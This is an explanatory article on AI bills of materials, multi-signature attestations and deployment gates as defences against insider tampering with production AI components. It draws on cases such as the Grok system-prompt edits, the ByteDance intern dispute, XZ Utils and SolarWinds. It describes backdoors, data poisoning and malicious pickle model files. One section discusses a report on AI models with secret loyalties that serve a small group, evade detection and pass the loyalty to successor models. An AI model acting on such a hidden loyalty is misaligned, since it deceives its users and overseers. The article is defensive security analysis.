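# AI bills of materials and multi-party sign-off for AI components in production

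## What AI components, bills of materials and signed approvals are

An AI bill of materials (AI BOM) is a machine-readable inventory of an AI system's components, their origins and their dependencies. Official texts also call it an SBOM for AI, after the software bill of materials it extends. A multi-signature attestation is a claim about a component, or an approval of it, that counts only when a required number of separate approvers have signed it. Both practices are meant to control what enters production, the live system that customers or staff depend on. The worry behind them is that one employee, or a thief with an employee's password, could change part of a live AI system alone.

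The AI bill of materials is an inventory adapted from software security, and the requirement for multiple signatures comes from an older rule against letting one person do a sensitive job alone.

### The parts of a deployed AI system

An AI component is any separately replaceable part of an AI system that affects its behaviour. Take a hypothetical assistant that answers customers' questions for an insurance company and can open claims for them. Someone who wanted to change what it does could go through any of these:

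- The weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that turn an input into an output. Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper, treat a model as a pairing of code and weights. Swap the weights and the company is running a different model under the old name.
- The small files that travel with the weights, such as the configuration and the tokenizer, which cuts text into the units that the model processes.
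- An adapter, a small set of extra weights that specialises a general model for one job. The general model's own file stays identical to the last byte while the answers change.
- The training datasets. They never run in production, but they shaped the weights, and Chaudhuri and colleagues think them arguably more important than the source code of the model's architecture. A person can mislabel examples on purpose, or a labelling program can have a bug.
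- The system prompt, a standing instruction in plain text that the model receives along with each conversation. One added sentence can change which claims the assistant will open.
- The retrieval index, a searchable store of documents from which the system copies passages into the model's input. A forged policy document in the index becomes a confident wrong answer.
- The libraries and serving code that load and run the model, with the flaws that any software can have.
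- Tool connections, through which the model can query a database or open a claim. The data, systems and actions that a component may reach are its access scope. If someone widens the claims tool's scope from opening claims to paying them, the same wrong answer now costs money.

Most of that list is not code. A developer can usually read a changed line of code and work out its effect, but nobody can do that with a changed weight. Dave Banerjee, who writes on AI security, says that developers write the instructions in traditional software, whereas frontier AI systems learn their behaviour from data, so an attacker's poisoned examples can alter a model without leaving an obvious trace in it. By contrast, anyone can read the system prompt, so a team may let people edit it without the review that a code change would get.

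### Software bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a nested list of the components in a piece of software, their subcomponents, and so on. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) compares it to a list of ingredients. In 2026, CISA and 17 partner organisations published the current guidance on an SBOM's minimum contents, which replaces a US government text from 2021.

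People usually argue for keeping such lists by pointing to Log4Shell, a flaw in the Java logging package Log4j. Chaudhuri and colleagues note that the package sat as many as twelve layers down in some products' dependencies, so many companies had no quick way to tell whether they were running it. A company with complete bills can search them for the package's name. CISA also wants recipients to be able to conclude that a flaw does not affect them if the bill does not list the flawed component, but that conclusion is reliable only if the bill is complete.

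An ordinary SBOM can leave out much of an AI system. CISA's minimum elements apply to AI software, but they allow a bill to omit files that are not code, and CISA leaves any additional elements for AI to other documents. On a literal reading, a bill for the insurance assistant could name every library and omit the prompt and the training data. Courtenay Ngo of Microsoft warns of the same gap and says an ordinary SBOM may also miss pre-trained models and weights. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which brings together the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries, published a voluntary list of minimum elements for an SBOM for AI. It adds entries for models, datasets and the flow of data between components to the general elements.

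A bill of materials helps much more with vulnerabilities than with attacks. Chaudhuri and colleagues distinguish vulnerabilities, which are mostly accidental flaws that a product inherits from its parts, from attacks, in which someone deliberately alters software before delivery. A bill works well for finding every copy of a part with a known flaw, but less well against someone who replaces a part and keeps the old name.

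### Digests and digital signatures

A digest identifies a file by its contents, so it works even when the file's name is misleading. It is a short value that a cryptographic hash function computes from the file. The same file always gives the same digest, and in practice changing any bit of the file changes the digest. With the hash function SHA-256, the digest of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the digest of "Hello", which differs by a single bit in the usual encoding, begins 185f8db3. Every SHA-256 digest is 64 characters long when written in hexadecimal, even for a weights file of several hundred gigabytes.

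A bill that lists digests therefore identifies the exact version of each component. The 2021 minimum elements had no field for a component's digest, but CISA added one in the 2026 edition. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's list includes a digest for each model and each dataset.

A digest doesn't show what a file does or who made it, and anyone can compute one, so an attacker who can replace both a file and its recorded digest will pass the check. Digital signatures let the recipient detect such a replacement. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) sets out the procedure. The signatory holds two related keys, a private one that stays secret and a public one that anybody may know. To sign a file, the signatory's software computes the file's digest and combines it with the private key to produce the signature. To verify the signature,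 the recipient's software computes the digest again with the same hash function and uses the public key to check the signature against it. The check fails if someone has altered the file since it was signed.

A digital signature is most safely read as proof that a particular key signed particular bytes. NIST goes further in the summary on its *Digital Signatures* page, where it says a signature assures the recipient that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. The recipient can also show the signature to a third party, which makes it hard for the signatory to deny signing later. But a signature can be tied to a person only while the private key stays secret, as NIST cautions in the standard. A thief who copies an engineer's key can produce signatures that no check can distinguish from the engineer's own. A signature on a malicious file is also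 as valid as one on a harmless file, because verification doesn't test whether the contents are safe.

### Attestations

A signature alone doesn't show what the signer did. If the insurance company finds a valid signature from a member of its security team on the assistant's adapter, she may have tested the adapter, built it, or only passed it along. SLSA's *Software attestations*, part of an open framework for supply-chain security, describes a raw signature as carrying a single bit of metadata. The signer and verifier have to agree in advance on what that bit means, and they need a new set of keys for each additional meaning.

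An attestation is a signed statement that makes an explicit claim about the component with a given digest. The signature covers both the digest and the claim. Software that follows in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, which defines an open format for attestations, matches an attestation to its component purely by digest. So an approval still applies to an adapter after its file is renamed. More usefully, it does not carry over to a new version that differs by even one byte.

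*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), sorts the possible claims about a model into three kinds. An integrity claim is that the model has a certain digest. A provenance claim is that a certain process produced the model from certain inputs. The third kind is an open-ended claim that the model has some property, such as a particular benchmark score. Each claim ends with the words "as attested by identity A". A production approval fits the third kind, with "this reviewer accepts this version for production" as the property.

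CoSAI acknowledges that attestations can be false. It recommends that the recipient first decide whose claims to trust, then check the signature, and only then believe the contents. An author who turns out to have lied loses that trust. This works reasonably well for a company that publishes models year after year and has a reputation to protect, but much less well against an employee who needs to lie only once to give customers a model with a backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present).

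### Insiders and the two-person rule

Official definitions of an insider differ. One version of NIST's *insider* glossary entry covers any person with authorised access, while another covers only an entity that uses its access in ways that those who granted it did not approve. The definition in CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* includes former staff and people who know the organisation well, and CISA counts carelessness and accidents among the threats. For signed approvals, the useful definition of an insider is someone who misuses legitimate access, or an outsider acting through the account of someone with legitimate access. The definition covers both because the company's systems receive the same valid login and signature in either case.

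Separation of duties is a long-standing defence against misuse by insiders. NIST's *SoD* glossary entry describes it as the principle that no user should have "enough privileges to misuse the system on their own". In NIST's example, the person who authorises a paycheck should not also be able to prepare it. A clerk who invents an employee would then need someone else to authorise the payment. An organisation can enforce this separation in advance, by barring anyone from holding both roles, or at the moment of action. The two-person rule does the latter by letting any authorised user take the first step and requiring a different authorised user to take the second. An m-of-n threshold generalises the rule by requiring at least m of n authorised approvers to sign.

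The stricter definition in NIST's *two-person control* entry requires at least two authorised people to keep the material under continuous surveillance, each capable of detecting an incorrect or unauthorised procedure. A payroll manager can meet that standard by looking at a name and an amount. The standard is much harder to meet for an adapter made of millions of numbers, and a colleague who signs because the first signature is already there does not meet it.

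NIST's catalogue of security controls also acknowledges limits to two-person approval. Its entry on dual authorisation, reproduced in G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53*, presents the control as a way to reduce insider risk. The entry recommends rotating the duty among people to reduce the chance of collusion, and it warns of the risk where a situation needs an immediate response. The companion entry on separation of duties, in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, limits the benefit to malevolent activity "without collusion", so it does not cover two people who agree to cheat and together satisfy a two-person rule.

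### Listing, approving and blocking

Suppose an engineer at the insurance company replaces the adapter. If the company's tools generate a new bill of materials after every change, the new bill lists the new adapter with its correct digest, even though nobody else has looked at the changed system. The bill records only what is present, so the company also needs a sign-off to record who accepted which version. Sign-off without a bill is also incomplete, because two colleagues may have carefully approved the adapter while the retrieval index, which nobody had listed, changed without their knowledge.

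A bill of materials and a signed approval are easy to confuse because a bill can itself carry a signature. In 2026, CISA made the bill author's signature one of its minimum elements. That signature assures the recipient that the bill is the one its author created. It does not show that the bill is accurate and complete, which CISA places outside its minimum elements, or that anyone accepted the components for production.

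Neither a bill of materials nor a signed approval stops the Friday change by itself. CISA describes an SBOM alone as data about components, and the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group concludes that an SBOM for AI "by itself is not sufficient" and must be connected to other security tools. Signatures alone are not sufficient either. Chaudhuri and colleagues report that Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, let developers sign their uploads so that users could check them. As of April 2024 few developers did, probably because managing the keys was a chore and signing slowed the upload.

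A deployment gate stops the change. It is an automatic check that admits a component to production, holds it or blocks it according to its attestations and a policy. According to SLSA, the primary purpose of attestations is to feed such automated checks. In CoSAI's version, the organisation that uses a model must check the signer's identity against its deployment policy and then verify the model's integrity, as close as possible to the moment of use. In the insurance company's case, the gate would compute the new adapter's digest, search for the required approvals of that digest, find none and refuse to deploy the adapter. This assumes that the engineer cannot bypass the gate or edit its policy.

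### Tampering and theft

Security specialists distinguish confidentiality (outsiders cannot read the system's secrets) from integrity (nobody has altered the system without authorisation). A thief who copies a model's weights breaches confidentiality, but the original keeps working as before and its digest stays the same. RAND, a US research organisation, devoted its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* to preventing such theft. Someone who tampers with a component breaches integrity, even if they take nothing. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, argues in *AI Integrity* that confidentiality has had some attention while integrity has had too little.

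An organisation also defends against theft and tampering differently. It limits theft by restricting who can read the weights, and tampering by restricting who can change them and checking whether anyone has. Bills of materials and signed approvals do almost nothing to prevent theft, because an employee can copy the weights to a private drive without deploying anything, and so without going through the gate. They defend against tampering, which is the subject from here on.

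Signatures expose tampering only if it happens after signing. A later change alters the digest and fails the next check, but an earlier change is already part of the digest that everyone signs. CoSAI distinguishes a claim made about a model at the end of training from the same claim made at publication, because a malicious insider could have altered the model in between. It recommends signing as early as possible. IAPS reports a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put a backdoor into the model DeepSeek R1 by placing malicious text in public code repositories that the developers used for training. Even if DeepSeek had signed the finished weights correctly, the signature would not have revealed the backdoor.

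## How one person can put a compromised component into production

An attacker who wants to change the insurance company's assistant needs write access to one of its components, or influence over someone who has it. Perhaps five engineers can deploy the assistant, but a labelling contractor, the volunteer who maintains a compression library and the product manager who edits the system prompt can all change what they deploy. Companies rarely publish who holds which permissions, so any account of who can normally change each component is a generalisation about common practice.

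One approval can't cover every way a component can be compromised. A reviewer who signs off on the finished adapter has no control over the library that loads it, and a signature on release day may come months after someone altered the training data.

### Training data and training code

More people can contribute to training data than to any other component. Data engineers add and filter files, contractors choose the labels, and when a developer collects text from the web, anyone who can publish a page can contribute, as Pliny the Liberator did with DeepSeek R1. The dataset owner has to approve the data before training starts by signing a fixed copy, with its digest. Nobody reads millions of documents, so in practice the owner approves a list of sources and a collection procedure. An insider who controls an approved source can therefore get malicious documents past the owner, and in experiments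 a few hundred documents have been enough to plant a backdoor.

Training code determines which data a run uses, which outputs it rewards and what it saves at the end. Researchers usually have broad write access to it because their work requires changing it many times a day. The relevant approval is review by a second researcher. A company that finds this too slow for every experiment can at least require reviewed code for any run whose weights may reach customers.

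The best-known accusation of insider sabotage in model training concerns an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. In October 2024, posts on Chinese social media alleged that the intern had injected code into the company's training machines, then sat through meetings about the damage pretending to know nothing. Rogelberg (2024) reported in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* that ByteDance confirmed dismissing an intern in August for malicious interference with training tasks. The company called the rumours of losses in the tens of millions of dollars and of 8,000 affected graphics processors "seriously exaggerated", and said its commercial projects and large models had not been harmed.

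ByteDance then sued the former intern, Tian Keyu, in a Beijing court, seeking 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. According to TechNode, the company alleged that Tian tampered with code in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how it allocated resources, and disrupted a research project in its commercialisation technology team. Mo and Goh of Reuters cite a Chinese legal newspaper's report of an internal memo in which ByteDance alleged deliberate sabotage through code manipulation and unauthorised modifications. TechNode reports that Tian repeatedly denied involvement before ByteDance sued.

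By October 2026 Tian was giving a different account. *挑战李飞飞*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, relays an interview he gave to Bloomberg. He admitted that he had acted wrongly, and said he had shut down a program another intern was running to free computing power for other researchers. The court found him in breach of contract and ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan, a sixteenth of the damages ByteDance had asked for. He also lost all his wages. Breach of contract is much narrower than sabotage, and IT之家 reports no finding on the alleged code tampering.

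Requiring a second signature at release would not have prevented the disruption on either version of events. It happened during research and, by ByteDance's account, did not affect any product, so no compromised component came up for release approval. If ByteDance's allegation is right, mandatory review of changes to shared training code could have stopped Tian, provided that interns had no other way to run modified code on the shared machines. If Tian's later account is right, he stopped a colleague's job without changing any component, and the obvious remedy is a permission setting that lets interns stop only their own jobs.

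### Weights, adapters and model files that run code

Once training ends, the weights are files in storage. The training system's account, infrastructure administrators and usually some researchers can write to that storage. If the company downloads its general model from elsewhere, whoever controls the publisher's account can also change what the next download contains. Two approvals should protect the weights: a signature on their digest when training ends, and a release approval that names the same digest. If an administrator swaps the file between the two, the new file's digest won't match the signed one.

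Adapters need closer review than their small size suggests. A product team can train one in a few hours and attach it to a model that another team spent months testing. If the company's release rule mentions only "the model", the adapter may go into production on its author's approval alone. The approver should also sign off on the model and adapter together, since tests on the general model alone don't show how it behaves with the adapter attached. Even tests on the pair may miss a backdoor.

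Some model files can run malicious code as soon as they are loaded. The traditional way to save a model in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, relies on pickle, a Python format that stores an object as instructions for rebuilding it. Loading the file carries out those instructions, and Python's documentation warns that a malicious pickle can run any code. An attacker therefore doesn't need to change the model's weights, and the model can pass every behavioural test while the machine that loaded it sends the company's passwords to the attacker. In 2024 the security company JFrog reported finding about a hundred models on Hugging Face that contained malicious code. Since early 2025 PyTorch has restricted what such files can do by default, but older versions and other loading tools remain in use.

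Anyone who can write to the model file can hide malicious code in it, including a stranger who uploads a useful-looking model to a public site. An approver who judges the model's answers will not catch the code, so the company needs a separate check on the file itself. This is one of the few checks that an automated approver does well. The company can have it accept only a format such as safetensors, which holds numbers and a short description of them.

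When a model is checked matters more than how many people sign off on it. A data scientist will often load a model on her own laptop to decide whether to submit it for approval, so any hidden code runs before the approval process starts. The model has to be checked before anyone loads it, or first loaded on an isolated machine.

### Software dependencies

The company's engineers choose libraries written by people outside the company. Approval usually means reviewing any change to the list of exact library versions and their digests. Without such a list, an attacker may not need to compromise the library itself. In December 2022, PyTorch's developers disclosed that some people who installed its preview version had also received a malicious package, because an outsider, without altering PyTorch's own code, had published it on Python's public package site under the name of a genuine dependency.

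A fixed list offers less protection when the maintainer is the attacker. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools included in most Linux systems. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending the project useful patches. Its maintainer, Lasse Collin, was overstretched, and in 2022 several other accounts, probably part of the same operation, pressed him to share control. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and in February 2024 published a release containing a backdoor that would have let its creator run commands on many Linux servers. The release carried Jia Tan's valid signature. By late March it had reached test versions of several Linux distributions. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, then noticed that logins on his test machine were taking about half a second too long and traced the delay to the backdoor.

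Requiring a second maintainer's signature might not have stopped it. The archive that users downloaded contained a build script that differed from the public source code, so Collin could have reviewed every public change and still approved a bad release. To catch the problem, he would have had to compare the archive with the source and treat as suspicious a kind of difference that was common in projects of this type. A signature threshold also doesn't ensure that the keys belong to different people. An operation that spent more than two years on one identity, and already had supporting accounts, could plausibly have supplied two maintainers.

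The insurance company's approvers would have seen a properly signed update from a respected project, and attackers have since published malicious packages with valid provenance. A delay would have protected the company better than another approver's signature. Freund found the backdoor about five weeks after the first bad release, so a company that waited two months before adopting new versions would have avoided it. That policy also delays routine fixes by two months, and urgent security fixes need an exception, which attackers can then try to exploit.

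### System prompts

The system prompt is the easiest component to change. Product managers and engineers can often edit it through an ordinary settings page, and an edit may reach every user within minutes. Prompt edits should go through the same review a company gives its code, with a second person approving the exact text. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, publicly explained two unapproved changes made to the prompt of its chatbot Grok within three months of each other in 2025.

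In February 2025, users found that Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, quotes xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, who said that an employee had pushed the change, thinking it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He said that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't fully absorbed xAI's culture, that Musk was not involved, and that xAI reverted the change as soon as people pointed it out. Babuschkin promised no new control in the posts that Nolan quotes. xAI lets users read its prompts, and he took the episode as a sign that the system was working.

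That description is generous, because customers did the reviewing after release. A required second signature would probably have stopped the February change. By Babuschkin's account, the employee wasn't hiding anything but did not ask anyone, and the requirement would have made them ask a colleague. The colleague might still have approved the change, since they too could have thought the line would help.

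The harder case came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, when somebody changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X, Musk's social network. Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when answering questions on unrelated subjects. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduces, xAI called the change an unauthorised modification that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI also admitted that it already had a code review process for prompt changes, and that whoever made this change had circumvented it.

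xAI reversed the modification, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), and promised several remedies. It would publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, where the public could comment on every change. It would add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review, and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. VentureBeat notes that xAI did not say who had made the change or how it slipped past approval. Grok told users that a rogue employee had done it, but a chatbot's reply is not evidence about its maker's staff.

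xAI already had a review rule of some kind, and it failed. Whether requiring a second signature would have stopped the edit depends on where xAI enforced the requirement. If review took place only in the code repository, and someone with access to the live settings could change them directly, then a gate on the serving machines that compared the prompt's digest with the approved one would have blocked the edit. But if that person could also change the gate's policy, or had the authority to make a colleague sign, an extra signature would have achieved little. xAI has not published enough for outsiders to tell which of these was the case.

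xAI soon failed to fully keep its promise to publish prompts. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler and xAI temporarily took it offline, as PolitiFact reports. This does not seem to have been an insider case, since xAI had announced an update to Grok. But in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison found that the history of xAI's published prompts lacked a system prompt line that xAI blamed for the behaviour in its retrospective. People at xAI were updating the public copy by hand, and he suggested updating it automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. Reviewers inside or outside the company can object to a line only if they can see it, so they need a copy of the prompt whose digest matches that of the one the servers are running.

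### The build and release step

After approval, a build system usually fetches the approved parts, packages them and may convert the weights to lower precision so that the model costs less to run. The build system's account can write to everything it packages. Release engineers and administrators control that account, and some of them can also edit the gate's policy or use an emergency override, a logged procedure for deploying without the usual approvals. Changes to the build system and the policy therefore need at least as many signatures as changes to the model. If a company requires two signatures on the model but only one on the policy file, one person can change the policy so that the model no longer needs a second signature.

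The American company SolarWinds made Orion, network-management software used by governments and large firms. Attackers got into the system that built Orion. According to CrowdStrike, a security company that investigated, the attackers' software swapped in an altered source file while Orion was compiling and then restored the original, so developers who inspected their source code would have found nothing wrong. SolarWinds signed the result with its genuine key and sent it to customers between March and June 2020. Up to 18,000 of them installed it. US officials, who identified the attackers as Russia's foreign intelligence service, later said they had gone on to compromise nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

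More sign-offs on the Orion source code would not have stopped this, because the source code was clean. A second signature helps only if it covers the finished product and the signer can check the build without relying on the build system. One way is to build the same source on two separately administered machines and release the product only if the digests match. That can work for packaging an AI model or converting its weights, as long as the tools always produce the same output from the same input. It works badly for training, because a second run of a large model costs as much as the first and will rarely produce the same bytes, even if nobody has interfered.

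### Hidden loyalties

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, raises the larger concern that a few insiders could use these routes to take political power. It warns of AI systems with secret loyalties, which appear to serve their official users but advance the interests of one person or a small group. A model with an ordinary backdoor only has to respond to its trigger, but a model with a secret loyalty would have to recognise opportunities to act on it and avoid detection, so the concern applies mostly to very capable systems.

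Their argument starts from the fact that seizing power has always required many people to cooperate, and that soldiers and officials can refuse. If AI systems take over enough of that work, refusal will no longer be a safeguard. Governments and armies may also come to rely on a few models, and one compromised model would then be in many offices at once. Very few people might be needed to insert the loyalty, particularly once AI systems do most of the work of AI development and fewer employees are watching. A disloyal system that helps build its successors could then pass the loyalty on to them.

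Nobody has publicly shown a deployed model with a loyalty of this kind, so the case rests on argument. Its weakest step may be the assumption that someone could train in a disposition that holds up in situations nobody anticipated and also survives testing. In experiments, some much simpler backdoors have survived safety training, which makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it. Competition between developers would also reduce the risk if institutions did not all depend on the same model.

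The February change to Grok was a cruder version of the same thing. It was an instruction that shielded the company's owner from criticism, and xAI said someone added it without his involvement. Users could read the instruction, and it didn't last. If someone had trained the same preference into the weights, users would have had no instruction to read.

The suspects in the Forethought argument include the heads of AI companies, which is a problem for multi-party sign-off because a two-person rule assumes that the second person is free to refuse. A chief executive can choose the approvers, dismiss them or order an exception, so a threshold that stops a junior engineer may not stop the chief executive. Davidson and his co-authors recommend auditing models for secret loyalties and making security strong enough to guard against insiders. An approver outside the company would at least be harder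 for the chief executive to instruct.

### The public record of insider cases

There is very little evidence about how often insiders tamper with AI systems. The two Grok changes and the ByteDance dispute are among the few cases with much public detail, and most of that detail comes from the companies. xAI has not named who made the Grok changes, and ByteDance's allegation and Tian's explanation describe different acts.

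In all three cases, the news also first came from outside the company. Users spotted both prompt changes, and ByteDance confirmed its August dismissal only in October, after rumours had spread. This suggests that conspicuous cases are more likely to become known. Grok posts its answers where millions of people can compare them, whereas the insurance assistant talks to one customer at a time. An employee who altered it to favour a relative's claims might never prompt a complaint. The small number of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that tampering is rare.

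Public reporting from 2026 seems to have added little about tampering by insiders, apart from the outcome of the ByteDance suit. One prominent prosecution that year concerned theft. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer who took thousands of pages of confidential information, was convicted in January after a federal trial in San Francisco. He was found guilty of seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of stealing trade secrets about the systems Google uses to train large models. The Standard's *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* reports that the judge later threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding intended his conduct to benefit the Chinese government or knew that it would, but found the evidence on trade secrets sufficient.

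## What an AI bill of materials lists

Anyone investigating a suspected change to an AI system first needs to know what the system consisted of before the change. Two official, voluntary lists from 2026 set out what a bill of materials should record, one for software in general and one for AI systems.

### Elements for all software

The general list is CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, published on 29 July 2026. According to TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components*, it has 17 data fields, up from seven in the 2021 version, and creates no new legal requirement.

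Nine of the fields describe the bill itself. They give its author, the author's signature, its version and date, the data format and the tool that produced it (each with a version number), and the generation context. Generation context is the stage at which the author made the bill: before the build (from source code), during the build, or after it (from the finished product). The stage would have mattered at SolarWinds, because a bill made from Orion's source code would have described clean files while customers were installing altered ones.

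The remaining eight fields describe each component: its name, version, producer, licence, identifiers, digest, the algorithm used to compute the digest, and its dependencies. An identifier is a standard string that software can look up in a database of known flaws. One common kind, the Package URL, combines the site a component comes from, its name there and its exact version. CISA now also asks for the dependencies of dependencies, which is where many products had Log4j. The 2021 text covered only a product's top-level dependencies.

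### Seven clusters for AI systems

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group adds 50 elements for AI to the general ones. It sorts these 50 into seven clusters and leaves the list open to expansion.

The metadata cluster describes the bill itself. Nine of its ten elements match the nine that CISA uses, and the tenth is the dependency relationship, which the working group defines more broadly. For CISA, one component depends on another if it needs the other to operate. The working group also counts a component that is largely derived from another. An adapter depends on its general model in CISA's sense. A model doesn't need its training data to run, though, so an author who followed only CISA's definition could leave the data out of the dependency graph.

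The system-level cluster covers the AI system as a whole. Its components element is the inventory itself. Its data flow element records which component passes data to which, including outside services, and which protocols AI agents use to exchange messages. An investigator needs this record to work out how far a problem can spread, for instance from a forged help page to a payment tool.

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group gives models, databases and other software tools as examples of system components. A system prompt could go under "other", but it isn't named in any element of the seven clusters, and someone who writes a bill of materials by working through the examples will probably leave it out. This is a serious gap, since the prompt is the easiest component to change.

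The models cluster has 13 elements. One of them, the digest, ties the others to a particular file. The working group's definition of the digest refers to an executable file, as the definition for ordinary software does, but its example shows that model weights also count. The tokenizer and configuration can change without changing the digest of the weights, so a careful author gives each file its own digest.

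The model's description includes its lineage, which records the earlier model it came from by fine-tuning or distillation (training one model on another's outputs), along with any known descendants. Digests can't show this relation because fine-tuning changes the weights, so parent and child have unrelated digests. If someone finds a backdoor in the parent, the company needs the recorded lineage to find the child. The cluster also allows several producers for one model, such as the companies that did the pre-training and the fine-tuning, whereas CISA wants exactly one producer per component.

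The training properties element records the techniques used at each stage, for example reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers steer the training. An investigator can use it to work out who could have influenced the model. If the developer used human feedback, the raters could have tampered with the model, as could the people who labelled the data. But the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group suggests filling in this element with a link to documentation, and somebody can change the linked page after the author has signed the bill.

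In the datasets cluster, provenance is probably the most useful element. It records the sources, the collection method, the creator, and the cleaning and labelling steps, or how the data were generated if they are synthetic. If a website is found to have hosted malicious text, the company can search its bills for datasets that drew on that site. The dataset dependency relationship covers labelling and filtering tools as well as any parent dataset, so the company can also trace a bug in a labelling program to every dataset the program processed.

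A dataset's digest matters more than a model's for identifying which version was used, because the dataset cluster has no separate element for a version or a date. Authors can also record statistics such as the mean and variance, which might expose a clumsy change, but a few hundred poisoned documents among millions would hardly affect them.

None of the 50 elements is specifically for linking a model to the datasets it was trained on. An author can note in a dataset's description that it was used for fine-tuning, and can mention datasets in the model's lineage. A reader can use these notes to match one model with one dataset, but a company with thirty adapters needs a program to do the matching, and the program has to rely on links that the data formats provide.

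The other three clusters are smaller. The infrastructure cluster lists the libraries, frameworks and firmware that run the system, and can link to a separate bill for the hardware. Security properties include controls, certifications and a link to a database of known vulnerabilities. A link works better than a copied list because people keep finding vulnerabilities after the bill is issued. Performance indicators cover security test results and operating figures such as uptime. Uptime seems out of place here because it changes by the hour and doesn't help identify a component.

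### A support assistant's inventory

Suppose an online shop runs a support assistant that answers customers' questions and can issue refunds. The shop starts from an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, and supplies everything else itself. The versions and digests in this inventory are fictitious.

| Component | Producer | Version | Digest begins | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
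| General model | Outside developer | 2.1 | 4fa9 | Public model site; training data undisclosed |
| Adapter | AI team | 5 | c813 | Fine-tuning of general model 2.1 on dataset 3 |
| Fine-tuning dataset | Data team | 3 | 07be | Past support chats, with a contractor's labels |
| System prompt | Product team | 212 | 9d52 | Shop's code repository |
| Retrieval index | Website team | 1 October | b36c | Help pages and returns policy |
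| Refund tool | Payments team | 1.4 | 61ef | Shop's own code |

A complete bill would also include the tokenizer, the serving software and its libraries, and the embedding model, which turns each help page into a list of numbers so that the index can find pages by meaning. People easily forget the embedding model because customers never see its output.

The assistant is at the top of the dependency graph and includes the general model, the adapter, the prompt, the index and the refund tool. The adapter needs version 2.1 of the general model to run and was trained on version 3 of the dataset. The dataset connects to the assistant only through the adapter. The machine that runs the assistant has no copy of the dataset, so a tool that builds a bill by scanning that machine will miss it.

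Data flows along different paths. The prompt, the customer's message and passages from the index go into the model. The model and adapter produce an answer or a refund request, and the request goes to the refund tool.

### Tracing a corrupted dataset

The shop has two more systems. An email sorter uses a second adapter, which another team also trained on version 3 of the dataset. A search tool for staff uses the general model and the retrieval index with no adapter. The shop then discovers that the contractor mislabelled some of the chats in version 3, so that any customer who uses a certain phrase appears to deserve a full refund.

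An investigator searches all the shop's bills for the dataset's digest, which begins 07be, and finds two adapters trained on that dataset. The investigator then looks for every system that includes either adapter, and finds the support assistant and the email sorter. The staff search tool shares two components with the assistant, but none of its components trace back to the dataset, so it can keep running. Without the bills, the shop might have switched off all three systems, or only the assistant.

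Some of the damage is less obvious. If the AI team set aside 500 chats from version 3 as a test set, the adapter's good test scores are also suspect, because the answers counted as correct include the contractor's. The investigator will see this only if someone recorded the test set's parent under its dependency relationship. If the shop collects the assistant's new conversations into version 4 of the dataset, that version will contain the compromised adapter's answers, even if the contractor never touched it. A bill can represent this without a circular dependency if each version has its own entry, so that dataset 3 leads to adapter 5, which leads to dataset 4.

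The shop also needs its old bills, to look up which version of the dataset each adapter came from. CISA asks for a new bill with every version or update of the software. If adapter 4 came from version 2 of the dataset, and the contractor started work only on version 3, the shop can go back to adapter 4 the same day. It still has to retrain adapter 5, because deleting the dataset won't repair it. The bills don't record which customers received improper refunds, so the shop needs the refund tool's logs to find them.

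### CycloneDX and SPDX

Tracing a dataset to an adapter requires a machine-readable link between them. CISA identifies CycloneDX and SPDX as two widely used formats, and both can record such a link.

CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) defines the current version, 1.7, as a formal standard. According to OWASP CycloneDX's *CycloneDX v2.0 coming soon*, version 2.0 is due in autumn 2026, and existing bills will keep working.

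CycloneDX lists a model as a component with the type "machine-learning-model". OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, from March 2026, uses Qwen-7B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud, as an example. OWASP treats the model's whole Hugging Face folder as the component and lists the files beneath it, including the configuration, some Python code and the weights, which are split into eight pieces. Each file has a Package URL with a revision identifier, which shows where to fetch that exact version. Checking a copy that is already on a server also requires the file's digest, which has a separate field in CycloneDX.

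A CycloneDX bill of materials can describe a dataset either in a short entry inside the model's description, which suits private data or a stray collection of files, or as a separate component that the model's description refers to. OWASP CycloneDX prefers a separate component for most security and compliance purposes, because the dataset can then have its own provenance record. A separate component also helps in the case of the corrupted dataset, because two adapters can refer to the same component. If each team writes its own short entry instead, the investigator may have to guess whether "support chats" and "customer conversations" are the same dataset.

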